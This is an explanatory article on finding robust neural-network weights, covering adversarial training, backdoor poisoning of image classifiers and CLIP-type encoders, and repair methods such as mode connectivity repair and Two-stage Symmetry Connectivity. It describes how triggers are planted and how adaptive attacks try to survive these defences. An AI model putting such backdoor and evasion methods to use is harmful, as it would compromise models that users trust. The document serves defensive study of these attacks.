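# Searching weight space for models that resist adversarial examples and backdoors

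## What does it mean for a network's weights to be robust?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, while the architecture (the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and how they connect) stays fixed. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can classify the same photographs equally well and react very differently when someone tampers with a photograph. Researchers working on robustness in weight space study which weights keep a network accurate despite tampering and how to reach such weights, usually starting from a model that somebody else has trained.

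One kind of tampering is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The other is a backdoor, behaviour that someone has planted in the model to appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Weight space and the loss

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point. Weight space is the space of all such points, and it has one dimension for each weight. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) uses a digit classifier with 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and ten outputs as its baseline. Even this small classifier has a weight space of 67,210 dimensions.

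The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. Every point in weight space has a loss, which can be pictured as the height at that point. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill, normally by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly estimates the slope from a small batch of examples and takes a short step. A point where training has reached low loss is called a mode, and the connected low-loss region around it is called a basin.

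A straight walk from one mode to another often crosses high ground. The rise on the way is the loss barrier, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define for two modes A and B of about equal loss L as

barrier(A, B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

The network is A at λ = 0 and B at λ = 1, and in between every weight is a blend of the two. The barrier is specific to this straight path. A curved path can often avoid it, a finding called mode connectivity.

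### Swapping two neurons

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is enough to show how strange this landscape is. Let

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Put (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) at (1, 1, −1, 1). One neuron now responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, and the network computes |x|. Swap the neurons and the point becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1), about 2.8 units away. The function is still |x|, because the output is a sum over hidden units and a sum does not depend on their order, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out for shallow networks in general.

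The midpoint between the two points is (0, 1, 0, 1), a network that outputs zero for every input. If the task is to return |x| at x = −1 and x = 1, the mean squared error loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. This rise in loss is a barrier between two copies of the same function. Large networks behave the same way. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) notes that a straight line between two reordered versions of a trained network tends to meet a high barrier.

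The number of such copies is enormous, since a layer of n neurons has n! orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues other symmetries besides reordering. With ReLU, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Neurons with weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) therefore compute the same function, but the midpoint (5.05, 5.05) gives an output about 25 times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily high.

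Some of the landscape's apparent ruggedness may come from the same solutions appearing repeatedly with their neurons in different orders. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions found by SGD would have no barrier between them if their neurons were suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms to find such a reordering and used them to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also constructed solutions, of a kind SGD does not find, for which no reordering works. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making the models wide enough can remove the barrier without any reordering. A review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), suggests from the evidence that the landscape may be essentially a single basin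 once symmetries are discounted.

A reordered copy is useless to a defender, though, because it computes the same function as the original and so has all the same weaknesses. The useful weights are those whose outputs match the original's on ordinary data and differ elsewhere, and there are many of them. Lanzillotta and Hofmann construct large regions around trained weights within which the outputs *on a given dataset* stay the same or nearly so. In one of their networks, with layers of 64 neurons, the weights can move about 300 times as far along directions within such a region as along arbitrary ones before the outputs on the dataset noticeably change. The outputs on other inputs can change much sooner.

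### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Nothing in that objective concerns the inputs right next to the examples, and a network can be correct on a photograph and wrong on a copy that looks identical to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the missing requirement into the objective itself:

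min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the point in weight space, x an input, y its correct label, E the average over the data, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, a search with fixed weights for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that the loss is low even under that change.

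Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from an input at or near x, moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs considerably larger networks than plain classification does. An architecture may therefore be large enough for accurate weights but too small for robust ones.

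The set S needs a size, written ε, and a way of measuring it. An ℓ∞ bound of ε means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. An ℓ2 bound of ε means that the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Under this ℓ∞ bound, an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 bound, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only a little more than 2 steps, but one who changes a single value can move it by half its range. A model that resists attacks under one bound may therefore not resist attacks under the other.

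### Backdoors

The standard backdoor uses a patch as its trigger. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with an example in which an attacker stamps a small black square in the bottom right corner of some training images and changes their labels to "0". A network trained on this data learns the ordinary task from the unaltered images and learns from the stamped ones that a black square means "0". It then classifies normal images correctly but labels nearly any image with the square "0". Poisoning the training data is the most common way to insert a backdoor, but an attacker who controls the finished model can also edit its weights directly.

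Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, attribute a model's ability to hold a backdoor to spare capacity, which they illustrate with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and that w and every clean input x are orthogonal to some direction η, so η·w = 0 and η·x = 0. Replacing w with w + cη leaves the score of every clean input unchanged. But if η is added to an input as a trigger, the score shifts by c‖η‖², and a large enough c determines the label whatever the rest of the input looks like. The clean loss is therefore constant along the straight line in weight space from w to w + cη, even though only w + cη has a backdoor. To remove the backdoor, a defender has to move the weights back along that line without knowing η.

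An adversarial example exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in a model. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model beforehand, and normally computes a new perturbation for each image. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data or the weights, but chooses the trigger in advance and can then reuse it on almost any input.

A model's behaviour alone may not show whether someone planted a backdoor, because models that nobody tampered with can also have patterns that flip many images to one label. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such trigger-like patterns, some of which succeeded more than 70% of the time even on ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with a small ε.

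### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, with neither trigger nor perturbation, that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, which the defender wants to be low. It makes sense to leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. If that class is "0", a patched "0" classified as "0" doesn't show that the trigger worked.

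Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under *every* allowed change. Checking every change is intractable, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. Because an attack may fail only because it is weak, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, as Croce and colleagues stress. Their benchmark uses AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images that withstood the previous ones. AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would find.

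Manoj and Blum report all three measurements for a small network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard and rather easy dataset. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding an X in the top left corner and labeling them "0". After ordinary training, the network misclassified about 1% of unmarked test digits, a good result by the usual standard. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, it classified essentially none correctly. When they added the X to digits other than 0, it classified essentially all of them as 0.

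| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean data | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, 5% poisoned | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, 5% poisoned | 97% | 91% | 0% |

The network trained on clean data is as vulnerable to PGD as the poisoned one, even though no attacker interfered with its training, while the response to the X appears only after poisoning. Adversarial training on the same poisoned data, with the same architecture, produces weights that pass all three tests. This result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the X was within the 0.3 bound and the training guards against changes of that size. The min-max objective gives no guarantee against a trigger outside S.

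Robustness lowers clean accuracy more on harder images. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the 98 adversarially trained models on that leaderboard had clean accuracy averaging 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

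### The defender's position

Most people who need a robust model start from a pretrained one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, describe a user who downloads a model from a public source, has a small amount of trustworthy data, and does not know whether anyone has tampered with the weights. Their experiments use between 50 and 2,500 trustworthy images, compared with 50,000 in the full CIFAR-10 training set. The attacker may have controlled the training data, the training procedure and the weights. After downloading the model, the user can change its weights and process inputs before they reach it.

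Scanning a model file does not show whether its weights contain a backdoor, because a backdoor in the weights adds no code to the file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found five malicious models. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan at the end of model files and later altered the chat template, the text that wraps each prompt. The count of five is therefore not an estimate of how many repositories contain backdoored weights.

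The user can measure clean accuracy on a few held-out images and estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model directly. Measuring attack success rate requires the trigger, so a user repairing the model is trying to lower a rate that only the attacker can measure. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists repair among the defender's aims, meaning removal of the backdoor while keeping the model useful, with some loss of clean accuracy. Repair that changes the weights is also called purification.

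Several ways of searching for better weights are in use:

- Train a curve of low loss between two models and pick a model from somewhere along it.
- Sample many settings from a region of weight space and keep those that do well.
- Treat the weights as uncertain, as Bayesian neural networks do, and combine the predictions of many settings drawn from a probability distribution.
- Steer training towards flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights shift a little.
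- Average the weights of several fine-tuned models, that is, models that have had some further training, in the hope of diluting a backdoor that only one of them carries.
- Look for a single direction in weight space that carries the backdoor, and subtract it.

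## Can a path between two models lead to a robust one?

Each point on a low-loss curve between two trained networks is a network that does the task about as well as those two. Even if both of the original networks carry a backdoor, some of the networks between them may not.

### Training the curve

The usual choice is a quadratic Bézier curve, which Zhao and colleagues write as

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t from 0 to 1.

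Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two models, and θ is a third point in weight space, called the control point. The curve runs from w₁ to w₂ and bends towards θ, normally without reaching it.

Take a weight space of two dimensions, with ends at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the control point at (1, 1). At t = ½ the three coefficients are ¼, ½ and ¼, so the curve passes through

¼(0, 0) + ½(1, 1) + ¼(2, 0) = (1, ½).

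The straight line would have passed through (1, 0). At t = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, which gives the point (0.2, 0.18), still close to the first model. The arithmetic is the same for each of the millions of coordinates in a real network.

Training leaves the two ends alone and adjusts only θ, so as to minimise the average loss over the curve:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(φ(t))], with t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

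Each training step draws a random t, computes the weights φ(t), measures the loss ℓ of that network on a batch of data, and moves θ to reduce it. The gradient for θ is the gradient for φ(t) multiplied by 2t(1 − t). This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the curve and 0.18 at t = 0.1, so samples from the middle have the most influence on the curve's shape.

### Mode connectivity repair

Zhao and colleagues were the first to use such a curve to remove backdoors, a method that later papers call mode connectivity repair. The user takes two models, both possibly backdoored, trains a curve between them on a few clean images, and keeps a model from between the curve's endpoints. Training on clean images doesn't reinforce the response to the trigger, so the response can fade along the curve while clean accuracy stays high.

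To test this, they stamped a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images, relabelled those images as one class, and trained a pair of models on the result. They did this with VGG, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and with a 26-layer ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The trigger worked on at least 98% of images at both ends of each curve. It mostly failed between about t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. Clean accuracy was lowest near the middle, so they took their repaired models from nearer the ends, at t = 0.1 for VGG and t = 0.2 for the ResNet.

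They compared the path with fine-tuning on the same clean images and with pruning, which deletes the convolutional filters that matter least to the output and then retrains the rest. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Clean images | Method | CIFAR-10 (VGG) | SVHN (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Path | 88% / 1.1% | 96% / 2.5% |
| 2,500 | Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 96% / 14% |
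| 2,500 | Pruning | 88% / 43% | 96% / 80% |
| 250 | Path | 77% / 3.3% | 89% / 4.3% |
| 250 | Fine-tuning | 74% / 1.9% | 89% / 63% |
| 250 | Pruning | 82% / 79% | 91% / 92% |
| 50 | Path | 63% / 2.5% | 82% / 16% |
| 50 | Fine-tuning | 46% / 2.8% | 76% / 60% |
| 50 | Pruning | 81% / 82% | 89% / 94% |

Pruning kept the models accurate but left the backdoor largely in place. With VGG on CIFAR-10, the path and fine-tuning both removed the backdoor, but the path kept more clean accuracy. On SVHN, their accuracies were close, but fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 250 clean images, fine-tuning kept 83% clean accuracy and the path kept 77%, but the attack success rate was 20% after fine-tuning and 2.3% with the path. Adding random noise to the weights did not help, and attack success stayed above 90% on the CIFAR-10 models.

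Fine-tuning is also sensitive to its learning rate, the size of each training step. With 1,000 clean images and a small rate, fine-tuned VGG models kept more clean accuracy than models from the path, but the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. A larger rate removed the backdoor faster but reduced accuracy more. A user who doesn't have the trigger can't test whether the backdoor is gone. The path gave steadier results. Over ten runs on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with different starting points and learning rates, attack success averaged 1.2%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

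The user still has to choose t, the position along the path. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving along the path until clean accuracy is 6 percentage points below the end model's, or 10 points if the user can only estimate accuracy by cross-validation on the clean images. They based the 6-point figure on the attacks they had measured, so there is no particular reason to expect it to suit other kinds of attack.

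A user with a single suspect model can fine-tune it and then connect the original to the fine-tuned copy with a path. Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 2,000 images. With a path trained on 250 images, the trigger stopped working altogether by t = 0.25. But the fine-tuned model at the far end had also lost the backdoor, and it was more accurate on clean images than the model at t = 0.25. In this example, the user would have done better to keep the fine-tuned copy.

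They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence but can't alter the user's clean images. This attacker trains two backdoored models, then trains a path between them on poisoned data, updating the two end models as well, until the trigger works on more than 95% of images at every point on the path. The attacker then releases the two end models, and the user trains a new path between them on clean data. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.27 had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% attack success. The attack narrowed the repaired part of the path to roughly t = 0.25 to 0.75, so a user who had chosen t = 0.1 from the earlier results would probably have kept a backdoored model. Fine-tuning on clean data worked nearly as well against the same attack, with 88% clean accuracy and 4.1% attack success, so both ways of retraining undid most of the attacker's preparation.

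### The barrier in robust loss

Training on clean data maintains neither a backdoor nor resistance to adversarial examples. Models along a path trained on clean data could therefore lose a backdoor but also become more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Zhao and colleagues checked this with VGG on CIFAR-10, this time using the whole training set. They joined three kinds of pair: two ordinary models, an ordinary and an adversarially trained model, and two adversarially trained models. They measured the ordinary loss and the robust loss at nine points along each path. The robust loss is the loss on adversarial examples made by ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. It had a barrier on every path, while the ordinary loss had none. The barrier was more pronounced when at least one end was adversarially trained. Models between two adversarially trained ends were less robust than either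 end, although their ordinary loss was similar.

They then trained the path itself adversarially, by minimising over θ

E[ max over δ in S of L(φ(t), x + δ) ].

This removed the barrier between two adversarially trained models, but not the one between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models of these two kinds are not connected in robust loss. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they searched only for curves of one shape, with a single control point, and a path with more bends might still connect them. In practice, though, a path that takes little compute to find still passes through models worse than both the ordinary model and the robust one.

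The robust loss along each path rose and fell with the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, a measure of how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. Zhao and colleagues try to prove that the two should move together, assuming that the ordinary loss is constant along the path. But they differentiate this assumption with respect to the input, which is valid only if the loss is also constant along the path for all inputs near the data point. In that case the curvature would be constant too, and there would be no barrier to explain. The correlation is therefore an experimental finding without a good explanation.

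Combining several models from a path adds little protection. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the outputs of randomly chosen models on an ordinary path, the success rate of adversarial examples built against the model at one end fell only from 85% to 79%. Adversarial examples often transfer between similar models, and the models on a path are similar.

A trained path seems to have few properties beyond those its training objective covers. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) changes the objective to keep the loss low throughout a neighbourhood of the curve, and some models between the two ends then have lower loss than the average of the ends. It studies generalisation and shifts in the data, not attacks. Robust mode connectivity, another variant, trains paths against perturbations under more than one norm.

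### Later tests of the repair

The backdoor results were weaker when other researchers tested other triggers. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran mode connectivity repair against about a dozen attacks, mostly with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The defender had 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images, and used the model at t = 0.4 along the path.

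At the original poisoning rate of 10%, the repair still worked against BadNets, the patch attack that Zhao and colleagues had used, reducing attack success from 94% to 2%. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attack success after the repair was 18%. Against SSBA, which hides a different, nearly invisible trigger in each image, the repair only reduced attack success from 94.9% to 92.1% with 5% of the data poisoned. The success rate of the Blended attack, which overlays a faint Hello Kitty picture on the whole image, stayed at 99%.

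Even the simple patch, BadNets, survived the repair in other settings. With 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, it was still at 55% on a VGG network and 70% on Inception-v3, another classifier. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, it was still at over 99%.

Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to where the two endpoints lie. In the one-model form of the repair that they describe, the second endpoint is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the first and normally lies in the same basin. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that even a straight line between two models tends to have low loss if they share the early part of their training, and these two share nearly all of it. A curve between them therefore starts with low loss on clean images, so training has little to correct and can leave the backdoor in place. In a plot for one SSBA model, the loss on triggered images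 stays low along the entire curve.

This explanation applies to the one-model version. Zhao and colleagues obtained their main results with two independently trained models, which usually lie in different basins. It is not known how well the two-model version would work against SSBA, and few users have two separately trained copies of the model they want to repair.

### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

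Peng and colleagues propose a remedy called Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which creates the distant second model by reordering the neurons in a copy of the original. The copy still has the backdoor, but it lies elsewhere in weight space and can serve as the other endpoint of a curve.

One round of TSC has five steps:

1. **Permute a copy.** Run the clean images through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds. In each hidden layer, choose the reordering P that makes the sum of ‖x − Px‖² over the images as large as possible, where x is the list of responses in that layer. Each neuron's place then goes to one that behaves as differently as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, finds the best reordering of a layer. Reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match keeps the network's output the same.
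2. **Train a first curve** from the model to the permuted copy, using only clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. **Realign that network.** Reorder its neurons again, this time to make their responses as similar as possible to those of the starting model.
4. **Train a second curve** from the starting model to the realigned network, again on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
5. **Fine-tune the result** for five passes over the clean data at a very low learning rate, and use it as the starting model for the next round.

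Peng and colleagues run three rounds for ordinary classifiers. One round did not reliably remove the backdoor. At t = 0.4, the curve's coefficients are 0.36 for the starting model, 0.48 for the control point and 0.16 for the far end, so the first round's output still contains a good deal of the backdoored model.

The two-neuron network for |x| illustrates the first step. Its neurons respond with (1, 0) to x = 1 and with (0, 1) to x = −1. Keeping their order gives a total squared distance of 0 and swapping them gives 4, so the method swaps them. The network halfway between the original and the swapped copy always outputs zero.

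Peng and colleagues start the control point at the midpoint of the two ends, so the first curve is a straight line before training. In a large network, the model in the middle of that line has lost much of the original's accuracy on clean images and much of its response to the trigger. Training on clean images then has to rebuild the ordinary task, but it doesn't rebuild the response to the trigger. This is probably the main reason the first curve works where mode connectivity repair fails. The first curve also loses some accuracy, because a few thousand images are not enough to rebuild the task completely. The second curve is meant to recover some of that loss.

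Reordering neurons before joining two networks was already a known technique, but it was used to make the networks match. *BUMP* (2026) calls two networks aligned when the neurons of one have been reordered to match the other. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) looks for the best curve between two networks when reordering is allowed. According to Peng and colleagues, it found that alignment improved both accuracy and robustness along curves between adversarially trained models. TSC deliberately makes the networks match poorly for its first curve and well for its second.

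### How well it works and what it costs

The table compares the two methods on Peng and colleagues' tests. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent.

| Data and share poisoned | Attack | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | BadNets | 92.6 / 88.7 | 92.2 / 7.6 | 89.2 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | Blended | 93.7 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 99.0 | 90.1 / 10.5 |
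| CIFAR-10, 5% | SSBA | 93.3 / 94.9 | 92.9 / 92.1 | 89.4 / 2.2 |
| ImageNet100, 1% | BadNets | 84.6 / 99.9 | 85.1 / 99.9 | 78.1 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet100, 1% | Blended | 84.9 / 98.0 | 85.0 / 97.6 | 75.9 / 6.4 |
| ImageNet100, 1% | SSBA | 84.0 / 99.4 | 85.1 / 97.7 | 79.9 / 4.9 |

Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings attack success below 15%. TSC did so in every test on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The threshold is generous, because a ten-class model with 90% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes would put only about 1% of images from other classes into the attacker's class. Some of the backdoor probably survived in TSC's worst CIFAR-10 result, where a 5% version of Narcissus, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, still succeeded 14.5% of the time.

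Simpler methods can do as well as TSC on particular attacks, so the case for TSC rests on its consistency across attacks. On the SSBA model, FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning aimed at flat minima, cut attack success to 2.9% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%, three points higher than TSC did. Against the Blended attack, though, FT-SAM left the success rate at 30%, and a neuron-pruning method left it at 19%.

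The comparison with mode connectivity repair is somewhat uneven because three rounds of TSC train six curves, each for 200 passes over the clean data, while the older method trains one. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the permutation. TSC's 1,200 total passes over 5% of the data process as many images as 60 passes over the full training set. Peng and colleagues trained the original CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes, so TSC saves a user much more trusted data than computing time.

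TSC also lowers accuracy. The drop was about 3.5 to 4 points on the three CIFAR-10 models in the table, and between 2.6 and 9 points on the backdoored ImageNet100 models that began above 83%. These losses combine the effect of removing a backdoor with the effect the method has on any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose measuring the second effect by running the same defence on a twin, a model trained in the same way without the poison. Peng and colleagues made a similar check on unpoisoned models and found that TSC reduced clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100, so a user who applied it as a precaution to a model that was never backdoored would lose two or three points.

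Gains in accuracy can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench, a widely used set of attacks and defences, trains its models for the WaNet attack without ever lowering the learning rate. These models have unusually low accuracy, which ordinary fine-tuning raises whether or not there is a backdoor to remove. Peng and colleagues built their classifier experiments mainly on the same code. In their results, mode connectivity repair raises the clean accuracy of a WaNet model on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 points but leaves attack success at 21%. The original training may explain this gain too.

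### Models trained without labels

Unlike many defences, which need labelled images, TSC needs only the model's training procedure and some clean data. It therefore also applies to encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. SimCLR trains an encoder without labels by making it produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a photograph and its caption get similar features.

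BadEncoder, the main attack in these tests, makes the features of any triggered image resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. A classifier built on the encoder inherits the backdoor even if its own training data is clean. Peng and colleagues tested SimCLR encoders by training a linear classifier on their features. They used two rounds of TSC and took models at t = 0.25, because encoders needed less change to lose the backdoor.

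| Encoder and its training data | Task | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | STL10 (objects) | 76.7 / 99.7 | 74.9 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 4.4 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | SVHN (digits) | 63.1 / 98.7 | 57.4 / 65.6 | 64.1 / 10.3 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | STL10 (objects) | 94.9 / 99.0 | 90.2 / 2.1 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| SimCLR, ImageNet | SVHN (digits) | 72.6 / 99.2 | 71.3 / 34.2 | 66.4 / 3.6 |
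| CLIP, no added classifier | STL10 (objects) | 94.1 / 99.9 | 91.5 / 99.9 | 90.3 / 0.9 |
| CLIP, no added classifier | CIFAR-10 | 70.0 / 99.4 | 62.5 / 99.1 | 41.6 / 1.3 |

Mode connectivity repair did better on SimCLR encoders than on most classifiers. It removed the backdoors aimed at STL10 and at traffic signs, and kept slightly more accuracy than TSC on STL10. It failed on SVHN and on every CLIP task. After TSC, attack success was at most 10.3% on the SimCLR encoders under BadEncoder and at most 5.3% on CLIP.

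The CLIP results also show how a repair can damage a general-purpose model. CLIP's original training set is not public, so Peng and colleagues used MS-COCO as the clean data. It has about 120,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes, far more than the few thousand clean images used in the other experiments. After TSC, CLIP's accuracy without an added classifier fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 17% on traffic signs. It rose from 71% to 75% on VOC 2007, whose photographs resemble those in MS-COCO. The encoder had apparently lost some of its ability to recognize kinds of image that the clean data did not contain. A user who measured accuracy only on photographs like those in MS-COCO would have missed the damage.

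### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support TSC with a theorem, which their abstract presents as a proof that the method raises the loss on poisoned images. The theorem itself is weaker. It compares two curves that begin at the same network A, one ending at B and the other at C. Suppose that in every layer, B's responses to a dataset are at least as close to A's as C's responses are. Suppose also that the corresponding layers of B and C have weights of equal overall size, that the two curves bend by equal amounts in each layer, and that the activation and loss functions never change faster than some fixed rate. Then there are two numbers U_AB and U_AC such that

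average loss from A to B ≤ U_AB, average loss from A to C ≤ U_AC, and U_AB ≤ U_AC.

These are upper bounds. If U_AB is 5 and U_AC is 10, the first curve may have a loss of 4 and the second a loss of 1. Moving the far end of a curve to a less similar network raises the upper bound, but the loss itself may rise, fall or stay the same. Any two finite losses have upper bounds in either order, so the ordering is informative only for the particular bounds in the proof, which add up the largest possible changes layer by layer. To guarantee that a backdoor is gone, a defender would need a lower bound on the loss for triggered images.

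The theorem also does not distinguish between clean and triggered images. Permuting the copy raises the upper bound on the loss for both, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why the second curve is necessary. A useful repair needs the two losses to separate, and they separate because the training data are clean, which the theorem does not cover.

TSC computes its reorderings on clean images because the defender has no others. This matters little for the first curve. A network and its unpermuted copy respond identically to every input, triggered or not, so any reordering can only increase the distance between them. But it leaves another gap in the second stage, because the realignment for the second curve reduces the distance on clean images and could either increase or reduce it on triggered ones.

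The measured losses are better evidence. On the SSBA model where the older repair failed, the loss on triggered images rises steeply along the first TSC curve. It rises gradually with distance from the starting model along the second, and the loss on clean images stays lower than along the first curve.

### Attacks designed for the new path

An attacker who knows about TSC could try to make every model on the first curve respond to the trigger. To test this, Peng and colleagues permuted a backdoored model and trained a curve between the model and its permuted copy on a mix of clean and poisoned images, updating both endpoints as well. One endpoint becomes the released model. They adapted eight attacks in this way, and TSC reduced their success rates to between 1.6% and 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and to less than 10% on ImageNet100.

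In a plot for the BadNets version, the attacker's own curve had low loss on triggered images, but the defender's first curve took a different route and had high loss on them. Peng and colleagues give two reasons: the defender trains only on clean images, and the attacker may have prepared a path to the wrong place, since many different reorderings can put the copy far away. However, the attacker in this test optimised only one curve and did not train against the full sequence of realignment, second curve and repetition. A stronger attack could simulate some or all of the defence while planting the backdoor.

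Attackers have also begun to shape the region of weight space around a backdoored model so that later training does not remove the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) steers the weights of CLIP-type models into a wide basin with little curvature, and reports attack success above 99.90% under nineteen defences. BadEncoder, the attack that TSC removed from CLIP, does not steer the weights in this way.

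## Can robust weights be found by sampling?

Building a low-loss path takes training. A simpler method is to sample many settings of the weights at random, test each one and keep the best. This can work only if robust settings are reasonably common in the sampled region and the user can recognise one.

### Robust settings exist, but training can miss them

For some datasets, one can write down a robust network by hand. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer, and then prove that training leads to other networks, which are easy to fool. Their simplest example has d training examples, each a list of d numbers. Example i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half the examples have the label +1 and half have −1. Two networks that give exactly the right output on every example are

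f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ·ReLU(2xⱼ/√d − 1) and g(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ·ReLU(xⱼ/√d),

where xⱼ is the number in position j of the input and yⱼ is the label of example j. Each network has one hidden neuron per example. In f, a neuron stays at zero until its number passes half of √d. In g, it responds to any positive number.

When d = 10,000, each example has a single entry of 100. An attacker picks an example labelled +1 and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to the −1 examples. In g, the neurons for those positions each output 0.0004, which together lowers the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1. This change has an ℓ2 length of 2.8. It has no effect on f, and an attacker needs a change of length at least 50 to flip any of f's outputs.

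Training favours g because its weights are smaller. Suppose that gradient descent with very small steps already classifies every example correctly and keeps going. Earlier theorems, on which Vardi and colleagues build, show that the weights then grow without limit while their direction settles on a candidate solution to this problem:

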